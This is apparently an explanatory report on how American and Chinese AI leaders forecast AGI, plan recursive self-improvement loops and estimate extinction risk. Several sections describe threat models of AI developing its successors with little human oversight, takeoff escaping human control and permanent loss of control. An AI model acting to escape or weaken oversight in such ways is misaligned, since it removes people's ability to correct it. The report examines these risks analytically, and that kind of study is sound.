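Amodei's 2023 forecast, which fell due between August 2025 and August 2026, required only that a model seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. Many users would say that current chatbots meet this standard. But by the time the forecast fell due, Amodei had moved to the much harder Nobel standard, so few people would count meeting the earlier one as the arrival of AGI.

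Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. That forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, even if 2026 ends without such AI. Anthropic made a firmer forecast when it told the White House in a March 2025 submission that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has only just begun.

The shortest of Liang's three possible timelines, two years, ended in July 2026, the month the transcript leaked. He had not claimed to have achieved AGI, and in May he had told his investors that continual learning was unsolved. His five- and ten-year timelines have not yet ended. Li gave only an earliest date, mid-2034, so his forecast will be wrong only if AGI arrives before then.

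OpenAI's leaders came closest to announcing that AGI had arrived. When the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was less definite about the exact date and model. He said that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He also wrote that the era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

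Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally repeat the claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Brockman's claim is unproven by the standard in OpenAI's own charter, which is that AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Neither score shows whether Astra meets the charter's standard, because neither comes with a human score for comparison.

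ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said the higher score was not proof of AGI, because closed, rule-bound puzzles are unlike the real world.

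Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today quoted the researcher Gary Marcus as objecting that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Astra meets one or two of the ten conditions in Marcus's own definition of AGI.

Altman and Brockman responded to the approaching deadline by becoming vaguer about what counts as AGI. Altman now belittles the term, and Brockman leaves it to others to decide in hindsight which model was AGI. This makes both of them hard to refute, but there may be an honest reason for it. According to The Low Down's account of the meeting, Liang agreed with an investor that AGI would have no critical point, although he expected progress to become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. If he is right, nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrived, even afterwards.

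Liang's vagueness seems to come more from doubt about the future than from reluctance to be held to an answer, at least on continual learning. Founders raising money have a reason to promise early results, but he admitted to his investors that nobody yet knew how to solve continual learning. Caution may also have played a part, and ChinaTalk suggests a commercial motive, since a company that is behind benefits if the race is far from over.

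Altman's case is harder to judge. He was willing to talk about timing when superintelligence was thousands of days away, but he disparaged the word AGI in the days before his company released a model that people could measure against it. That looks like prudence, but he could also have been sincere, because a model that gets nearly perfect scores on some tests and fails most of a workflow benchmark gives reason to doubt that a single word can describe it.

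## How leaders expect AI to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with little human help. In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and would in effect be humanity's last invention. People at the time saw this as little more than an intellectual game, according to *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, a guide to the subject in the South Korean newspaper 경향신문. In 2026 Altman said on a podcast that the singularity had already begun, and Zhipu promised to spend investors' money on a system that trains itself.

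### How the loop works

To build a better model, researchers think of a change, write code to try it, run the experiment, judge the result and put what works into the next training run. AI can help with each step. If it writes the code, the same researchers can try more ideas. The next model benefits from what they learn and can take on more of the work. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a gain counts as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task and passes to the system's successors. By that standard, a chatbot that corrects one of its own answers isn't improving itself.

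AI self-improvement sounds more alarming the more each round speeds up the next. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each model halves the time needed for its successor. The rounds would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so in theory an unlimited number would fit into two years. People would eventually have no time to examine one model before it had built another.

If six of the 12 months are spent on work that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for chips to finish a training run, only the other six months halve each time. The rounds then take 12, 9 and 7.5 months and never fall below six. After two years the company has finished two models and is working on a third. Two executives could therefore agree that AI will improve itself but disagree about whether to expect an emergency or a busy decade. Executives seldom give figures like these, but their arguments about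 chips, memory or robots are often about how much of each round AI can shorten.

### The American account: software building software

Anthropic set out its view of how AI could improve itself in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. A summary by the Chinese technology site 天极网, *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, lists three stages. In the first, AI helps with code and literature while people make every decision. In the second, AI designs, runs and assesses experiments, and people check its work only at important points. In the third, AI finds its own faults and builds its successor without people. The site says today's systems are in the first stage but moving quickly towards the second, and that getting from the second to the third would need only steady improvement in the same skills, not a breakthrough.

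Anthropic's main measurement is the share of code merged into its systems that Claude wrote, which rose from a single-digit percentage in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also said that the length of software tasks an AI can complete alone with a 50% success rate was doubling about every four months. If that continues, AI will handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

OpenAI's version is similar. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, the September 2026 post that set its target for an automated AI researcher, that it had already built an "automated research intern". The intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it and set the priorities. A person had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the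 road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI had also used its GPT-5.6 Sol model, with people involved, in the later training of a smaller model called Luna.

Both companies were assessing their own work. The share of code written by AI is also an awkward measure of self-improvement, since AI could write all the code for an experiment that a person thought of. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside and the Illinois Institute of Technology reviewed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found limited gains, confined to fields such as coding and mathematics where a machine can check the answer. According to the Kyunghyang Shinmun, they warned that a model grading its own work in other fields may become more confident in its mistakes. There is no comparable way to check whether a research question was worth asking, so the 80% figure covers the part of the job that AI was likely to take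 over first.

### Liang's roadmap

In the leaked transcript of May 2026, Liang describes a ladder to his investors over more than a dozen remarks.

| Step | What it adds | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The base for everything above it | In use |
| Chain of thought | Working through a problem in stages before answering | The advance of 2025 |
| Agents | Using software to carry out tasks | The advance of 2026 |
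| Continual learning | Learning on the job after training ends | Unsolved |
| Self-iteration | Researching and developing the next model | Expected after continual learning |
| Embodied AI | Robots that do chores and look after the elderly | Expected last |

In Liang's view, DeepSeek has wasted none of its work because each step builds on the earlier ones. Agents rely on chain of thought, which relies on the language model. Continual learning comes next because today's agents cannot retain what they learn. In Koutian Wu's translation, Liang says a model that can keep learning could do everything a human can, including research, and so could develop its own successor.

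Liang also had a practical reason for this order. Building general intelligence by hand is tiring and needs a great deal of data and labour, and he thought it poor value for money. If AI learns to do research first, it can help with everything afterwards, including robots. He called all this "our speculation". He said he wanted AGI to help make the next version of the model, and later the next version of the robot.

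The weak point in Liang's argument is the step from continual learning to self-iteration. Koutian Wu objects in his notes that remembering experience is different from posing a worthwhile research question, and that improving one component is different from safely changing a whole training system. Continual learning may be necessary but not sufficient for AI to do research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with Liang that continual learning is missing, and gave this as his reason for saying that self-improvement was only beginning.

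DeepSeek may find the missing step especially hard to achieve in China. At AGI-Next in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese researchers preferred safer problems, ones already shown to be solvable. He gave continual learning as an example of a riskier problem, because people don't know how to do it or whether it can be done (ChinaTalk's translation).

Liang used the word "singularity" for the moment when AI begins to develop its own successors, but said people called it that out of habit and that it was really "a gradual process", perhaps a long one. He sounds calmer than Altman, but he denied only that there would be a sudden break, and progress without one can still be fast. A quantity that doubles every four months, for example, grows with no sudden jump and is 64 times as large after two years.

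### Zhipu's smallest loop

Zhipu has been more open than DeepSeek about trying to build a self-improvement loop. In an internal memo, Tang Jie listed "fully self training" as one of four engines for the company's research, along with long tasks, autonomous agents, and security constraints that grow with a model's abilities. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* describes "fully self training" as systems creating new knowledge by playing against each other.

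By September 2026 the phrase covered much more. Zhipu announced that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising on its next GLM models and its "fully self-training system". 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes the whole 60% as funding for recursive self-improvement. In CNA's wording, the money also pays for the next GLM models, which any developer would have to fund anyway.

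The next GLM model is to train in environments that its predecessor built. The older model will generate and filter training data. Agents will turn real tasks into exercises, try them, write the programs that check the answers, and discard exercises that have no solution. AI will also improve the software that runs the models. The process will not be fully automated, because people will still spot-check the data.

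Tang published a result for the software part four days after the announcement. He wrote that in two weeks GLM-5.3-Flash had roughly tripled the throughput of the system that serves it, which runs on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. According to Yicai, an agent driven by GLM-5.3 did most of the work.

According to Tang, agents usually got stuck because they couldn't tell why performance had fallen, and rarely because they couldn't write code. A 20% drop in throughput shows that something is wrong but not where, and a full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore gave the agent small, quick checks of whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions. In one case the agent traced a delay through two programming languages and cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%.

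"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote. People still set the loop's goals, built its tests and reviewed every high-risk change. The loop made a model cheaper to run, which isn't the same as making it more intelligent, though Tang's team expects the tests to help train the next model. Levi Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that in November Tang went further and called self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would bring new risks for human oversight.

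Yao apparently regards self-improvement as "a very plain idea", a phrase quoted in Jacques Thibodeau's summary in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). It is unclear from this short, secondhand quotation whether Yao meant that the idea is obvious and labs should get on with it, or that it is too ordinary to deserve the excitement.

### Robots as cause or consequence

Tang and Liang both describe a self-improvement loop that an American researcher would recognise. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Americans expect a rapid software explosion, while Chinese scientists mostly envision a loop that passes through the physical world.

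Qian starts from a description by Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive. The builder first makes a brain that can handle language and images and judge the physical world, then gives it hands and feet. When it acts, the world's response becomes a signal for changing the model. Qian finds parts of this loop in many places. Yan Junjie of MiniMax says that AGI must handle several kinds of input. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers robots crucial if AI is to understand the physical world, and Eddie Wu argues that static data cannot complete a loop. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) independently reports that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring embodied AI as another route to AGI.

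A loop like this would be slow, because a robot cannot drop ten thousand cups in a second. Much more of each round would be time that AI cannot shorten. Qian suspects that circumstances helped make the theory attractive. China is short of advanced chips and strong in manufacturing, so a route to AGI that depends on robots favours China, just as a route that depends on computing power favours the United States. She adds that genuine belief in the theory probably developed alongside its convenience.

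Liang is a counterexample, since he puts robots last. Zhang Peng thinks a body helps to produce intelligence, whereas Liang expects intelligence to come first and then produce the body. His case also weakens the argument that a shortage of chips pushes founders towards robots, because he told his investors that resources were the biggest gap between China and America. The shortage may instead have pushed him towards having AI do the research, which he saw as a way to save effort.

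Qian acknowledged that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in robots and that Chinese scientists had not agreed on a single path. She also noted that Zhipu treated coding agents as central and that MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, about the share Anthropic later reported. MiniMax didn't call this recursive self-improvement. Qian advised watching what Chinese labs build, because they had little reason to use Silicon Valley's vocabulary. That reasoning was outdated within months, when Zhipu used the English term "recursive self-improvement" in an announcement to investors.

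*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, describes five levels of self-improvement. At the lowest, AI carries out improvements that people designed. At higher levels it chooses how to upgrade itself, and later what new experience it needs. At the highest, it refines the methods of improvement themselves. The paper describes a relatively clear path in software engineering and steeper obstacles in robotics, CNA reports. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, is one of the scientists Qian cites for placing embodied AI at the final stage of AGI. The two positions are compatible, because AGI may eventually require robotics even if self-improvement is harder to start there.

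Not all Western scientists expect a software-only loop either. Peter Bentley of University College London said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that recursive self-improvement would also require AI to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Qian's thesis describes a tendency among Chinese academics and institute directors better than it describes company founders. Even within Zhipu, the chief executive has described a loop that includes acting in the physical world, while the founder has published results from a software-only loop.

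### Three readings of Chinese belief

Analysts who follow these companies disagree about what their leaders expect. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, accepts that Chinese firms are working on self-improvement but says they think takeoff, the point at which self-improvement could escape human control, is still a long way off. He attributes this to their limited computing power and slower progress. Tang's "still far" fits this reading, as does the view of engineers in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* that an existential threat is distant because the technology is immature. Liang's view fits less well. In Koutian Wu's version of his remarks, he says that if his team stays together, everything else can delay AGI by half a year or a year at most.

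Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that Chinese firms were more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believed. He cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and earnings calls in which other labs talked of unleashing self-improvement. Zhipu's fundraising is good evidence for his view, though a company seeking US$5 billion has a strong incentive to make ordinary engineering sound exciting. Western companies do the same, and TechCrunch has complained that firms now sell simple coding automation as recursive self-improvement.

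Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies have come to accept AGI but not ASI. Eddie Wu is an obvious exception, since he called ASI "the ultimate goal" in a speech quoted by the Jamestown Foundation (2025). Liang's position is less clear. He expects AI to develop successors more advanced than itself, which would seem to lead to AI that surpasses human ability, but the benefits he describes are housework and care for the elderly.

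The three analysts are partly answering different questions, so they could all be right about the same founder. Chan addresses timing, Chorzempa addresses commitment and Thibodeau addresses how far AI will go. A founder could spend most of his budget on AI self-improvement, expect it to take fifteen years and assume that it will level off near the ability of a good engineer.

Spending would test Chorzempa's reading, especially the share of its chips that a lab assigns to automating research when paying customers want them too. Zhipu's accounts should eventually show something of this, and its next model will show whether its predecessor really built the training environments. To test Thibodeau's reading, an interviewer could ask Liang or Tang whether they expect the loop to stop at human level. Preparations to control systems more capable than their own staff would count against his reading,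 and Tang's plan for security constraints that grow with the model is a small step toward this.

If Chan is right that limited computing power makes takeoff seem distant, leaders who obtain many more chips should begin to expect it sooner, and those with the most should already expect it soonest. So far, the second prediction fits the evidence poorly. Alibaba has far more computing power than DeepSeek, yet Wu describes a self-improvement loop that has to wait for data from the physical world, while Liang describes one that can begin in software. However, Wu spoke eight months before Liang, and coding agents improved a great deal in between.

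## Extinction warnings and probability estimates

Long before AI models could help build their successors, American lab leaders were warning that AI might kill everyone. Altman's best-known warning is a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Altman ranked threats more by severity than by likelihood. He thought an engineered virus was more likely, but unlikely to kill every human being. He feared that a machine might remove people without hating them, because they were using resources it could use for its goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He gave no probability, and said it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether such AI was ten or a hundred years away.

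On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) printed in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the risk at 1% this century and someone who put it at 50% by 2030 could both sign it.

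### The numbers and what they measure

Amodei gave a figure two months later, when an interviewer asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had just advised people not to "freak out" about existential risk, which he described as the extreme end of a range of concerns, so it is unclear how much of the 10% or 20% was the risk of extinction.

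His better-known figure comes from a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that the interviewer asked for his p(doom), the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". It is unclear whether the 25% referred to the destruction of humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to mean a society-ending disaster, which differs from both the question and Amodei's wording. The two figures add up to 100%, so Amodei either counted every mediocre outcome as one of the extremes or was speaking loosely.

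Hassabis refuses to give a number. When Lex Fridman asked him in 2025 for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he said that a figure would imply precision that nobody has, but that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". He didn't know how quickly AI would take off or how controllable it would be. He also said he would be very worried for humanity if nothing like AI were on its way, given problems such as climate change and ageing. A single p(doom) would give an incomplete account of his view because it leaves out the risk of going without AI.

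The subject reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing both of gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. His estimate has a clear outcome and a deadline, unlike Amodei's, but it is one senior employee's estimate, and Anthropic has not adopted it.

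| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015 | No figure | End of humanity | None | Someone builds superhuman AI |
| Amodei | July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | None | None |
| Hassabis | 2025 | "Non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Civilisation destroys itself, in the interviewer's words | None | None |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
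| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Cited by Axios in 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None cited | None cited |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Cited by Axios in 2025 and 2026 | Up to 20% | Unspecified "p(doom)" | None cited | None cited |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | September 2026 | No figure | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |

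Amodei and Hubinger could hold identical views even though Amodei's figure is 25% and Hubinger's is just over 10%. Suppose both saw a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a 5% chance of extinction later, and a 10% chance of a disaster that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. They would answer 10% if asked about extinction within ten years and 25% if asked about the chance of things going very badly.

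A risk estimate depends as much on the period it covers as on the outcome it describes. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and if the danger stayed at that level for fifty years, the total would be 41%. The estimate also depends on what it assumes. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence without adequate alignment, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, could give 10% as the overall risk from this scenario or 20% as the conditional risk. Christiano's warning is conditional. So is the one in Amodei's January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently.

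"Catastrophe" can refer to harms of very different severity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups experts by what they expect from advanced AI. Its "extinction doctrine" covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control. The "catastrophic outcomes" that Hassabis discussed in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) include much less severe harms, such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems. He thought those attacks were "probably almost already happening", so saying only that he expected AI catastrophes would badly misrepresent his view.

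The numbers are therefore most useful as evidence that these men don't regard extinction as a fantasy. They are nearly useless for ranking the men by pessimism, and Amodei's two figures are not enough to show that he became more worried between 2023 and 2025.

### Who signed the public statements

The 2023 statement is better evidence of individual conviction than most petitions because the Center for AI Safety, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. American industry was not united behind the statement, and The Decoder noted that Meta and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, were missing from the signatories.

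The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched the second large statement on 22 October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed by the launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute (2025) then invited the public to sign, and the Center for AI Safety later gave a total of over 50,000 signatures.

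There seems to be no reliable count of either statement's signatories by country or employer, and a count for the 2025 statement would partly reflect where the campaign got publicity. No published account names the head of a Chinese frontier lab as a signatory of either statement. The known Chinese supporters of the ban are academics. One of them said that he and Professor Xue Lan supported it, at an event with the American senator Bernie Sanders that Pekingnology transcribed.

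The Chinese leaders' absence from the 2025 list is weak evidence of their views, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are not known to have signed it either. Any head of a frontier lab who signed would have been asking governments to prohibit the lab's own work. The 2023 statement called for nothing so specific, which makes the contrast in who signed it more meaningful. That contrast still doesn't prove the Chinese leaders disagreed, since they may never have been asked to sign.

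### What Chinese executives have said

Chan says that founders of Chinese AI companies do not issue warnings like Altman's of 2015. The clearest support for this comes from Robin Li of Baidu, who took the opposite view from Altman of what endangers humanity. In Tianjin on 18 May 2023, twelve days before the extinction statement, Li told the World Intelligence Congress that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma Qing, 2023) reported the remark in English.

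He did not deny that AI had risks. In Qufu that June, he called for laws, ethical standards and priority for risk prevention, along with room to experiment and correct mistakes, according to China Daily (2023). Most American executives would accept that list, which covers how to regulate a useful technology and does not mention human survival.

In an undated Chinese-language interview summarised by the broker uSMART, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said the risk of AI one day controlling or enslaving people was real but relatively distant, and that its probability was still very small (目前概率還非常小). This is the nearest thing to a Chinese executive's p(doom), and he offered it as reassurance. He said films such as *The Terminator* had made people worry too much, and that China should not stop developing AI out of fear.

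Zhou wants to act on more immediate AI dangers. In March 2024, as a member of China's top political advisory body, he said he would propose regulation of AI security. In an interview republished on 360's forum, he discussed problems of technology, content and ethics, with deepfakes used for fraud as an example. His company sells protection against digital threats, so he has a commercial reason to stress the ones that customers already face.

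The gloomiest public remarks came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, though not its founder. DeepSeek sent him to the state-organised conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, where he said he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity, according to *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025). Gizmodo adds that he expected AI to threaten jobs within a decade and wanted technology companies to act as society's "defender". He described a society under severe strain but did not predict human extinction.

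Among Chinese founders of frontier labs, Tang Jie of Zhipu has come closest to the American executives' concern about extinction. He said that AI self-improvement would bring new risks for human oversight, but did not say what would happen if oversight failed.

These statements support Chan's claim if "warning" means publicly saying that AI could end humanity. They do not support the broader idea that the subject never comes up. His claim could also be wrong if there is a warning in an untranslated speech, or if a company head signed a declaration drafted by scientists.

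### From silence to disbelief

Chinese founders don't warn of extinction, but concluding from this that they don't expect it requires several premises, each of which is open to challenge.

One premise is that the founders have had enough chances to speak. Robin Li has, but Liang either has not or has avoided them. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, reports that nobody from DeepSeek addressed the public between Liang's televised meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025 and Chen's appearance that November.

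The inference also assumes that outsiders would have heard a warning if anyone had given one. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume, without reading Chinese, that no conversation about AI risk exists in China. Chinese researchers know the science fiction and the Western arguments, and many follow the debate on foreign platforms. The objection is strong for scientists but weaker for chief executives, whose remarks are translated more often. A founder's warning that AI might kill everyone would probably reach English readers within days.

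The lack of warnings from Chinese founders suggests a lack of worry only if a worried founder would express his worry in recognisable terms. American leaders give probabilities largely because American interviewers ask for them, and both Amodei and Hassabis objected to the question. The question is less common in China. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a Chinese AI community less concerned with timelines or an intelligence explosion than with practical applications, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. This explains the missing probabilities well but the missing warnings less well, because a leader can warn without giving a number, as Altman did in a 2015 post. Tse's description also partly supports the conclusion that Chinese founders are not worried, since people who rarely think about an intelligence explosion probably don't fear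 one.

Finally, executives must be able to speak without risking too much. A Chinese founder who predicted human extinction would face a public unusually hopeful about AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Such a prediction might also annoy officials. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* describes a government that trusts its own control over technology and doubts Western warnings.

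Chen's speech shows that speakers can express some pessimism even at an official event. Chan reports that Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026, which should make the phrase safer for others to use. If founders begin to use it now, that would suggest politics was a large part of the reason for their earlier silence. If they still don't, it becomes more likely that they don't believe the warnings.

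A simple calculation shows how much these objections matter. Suppose a reader thinks a founder is as likely to fear extinction as not, and that only a founder who fears it would ever warn of it. If a fearful founder had a 90% chance of speaking out, silence lowers the probability that he is fearful from 50% to about 9%. If he had only a 20% chance, silence lowers it only to about 44%. Liang looks more like the second case. Li's and Zhou's views don't have to be inferred from silence, because both addressed the danger and played it down.

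A founder who disbelieves the extinction warnings might think that superhuman AI is impossible, that it is far off, or that the state could always switch it off. Kuo illustrates the last view by suggesting that Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Someone with this view could share Amodei's expectations about AI's abilities and still see little risk to human survival.

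### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics ask why American executives talk about extinction so much. On the day of the 2023 statement, the Los Angeles Times asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Three years later, Hubinger backed Coxon weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw this as either a blunder or "fear marketing".

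The charge is plausible. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. The company also looks more responsible than rivals that stay quiet. And if the warnings lead to strict rules, a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

Altman's post counts against this theory because he published it months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI model to sell. The timing is good evidence that his fear was real in 2015, but weaker evidence about what he says now, because a person can begin to profit from a belief he formed honestly. His tone has also varied. In 2024, a Stanford student asked him whether the prospect of AI smarter than any human scared him. He said "of course" and that it would be a bad sign if it didn't, but that he expected more good than harm (Stanford eCorner, *Smart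 AI and Society*, 2024).

Some people who give these warnings have little to gain from them. Coxon attacked both of his former employers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already counted at least ten people who left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Marketing would not explain why they quit, though it might explain why their former bosses express similar fears more mildly.

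The warnings are also risky as advertising. Hubinger told potential investors and customers that his company did not know how to control what it was trying to build. Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and a ban would destroy far more value than a reputation for power could add. A defender of the marketing theory could reply that in 2023 a ban seemed remote and the publicity was free, but that reply works better for the early warnings than for those of 2026.

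Meta also had AI to promote, so its absence from the 2023 statement is further evidence that talk of extinction doesn't reliably sell AI. But the companies had different businesses, and a warning that helps a specialist lab raise money might only alarm the advertisers and users Meta depends on.

Asked about one attack on his motives, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Fortune (2025) reports that he then spoke of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. The story explains why he wants AI to advance medicine quickly, but it does not show that he fears extinction. His loss also gives him a personal reason to dislike anything that slows AI down, including the regulation that his warnings encourage.

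Some versions of the charge are about whether developers can be trusted, not whether they are sincere. TechRadar's *An AI executive's dire warnings about the future are chilling* objects that developers are "commercial actors with products to sell" and unsuited to be caretakers of humanity. That could be true even if every warning were honest. It would be a reason to give someone else control over the response, but not to dismiss the danger as imaginary.

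Commercial interests also affect executives who play down the danger. Li was promoting Baidu's models when he named stagnation as the greatest danger, and Zhou had security products to sell when he said machine domination was distant. A reader who dismisses Amodei's 25% estimate because he sells AI has the same reason to dismiss Li's and Zhou's optimism.

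## Academics as China's public voices on catastrophic risk

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao said that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks.

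Most of the Chinese people who warn publicly about an AI catastrophe have academic posts like his.

| Scholar | Main post | Company role | Main claim | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua computing schools | None reported | Without action, AI will eliminate people | July 2024 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Former president of Baidu | AI is like nuclear technology, which people might have done better not to discover | 2023 |
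| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI | Chief scientist of RealAI, an AI security company | People have already lost control of AI that is still rudimentary | 2022 |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; professor at Peking University | None reported | In 20 years AI will do anything people can, and far faster | 2024 |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Formerly at IBM; led AI at the retailer JD.com | Safety must advance as fast as capability | 2024 |
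| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | None reported | AI could cause human extinction | July 2023 |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College | None reported | People could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI (as co-author of an article in *Science*) | May 2024 |

Huang and Zhou lead state-backed laboratories, and Zeng directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Three of the seven work or have worked for companies, so Chinese academics have some ties to the industry.

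Their warnings vary in severity. Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term or the long term, and that nobody had given a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his remarks. The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, which chose statements that show China's willingness to cooperate.

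Zhang Bo's claim is milder than it sounds, because he meant that neural networks are hard to control. At the time, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Logogram also quotes him as saying that people will lose control of machines that surpass their intelligence.

Huang has been writing about the subject since at least 2015, when he published an article that left open whether a machine "superbrain" would be an angel or a devil. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. By mid-2025 he preferred faster work on defences, saying that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield.

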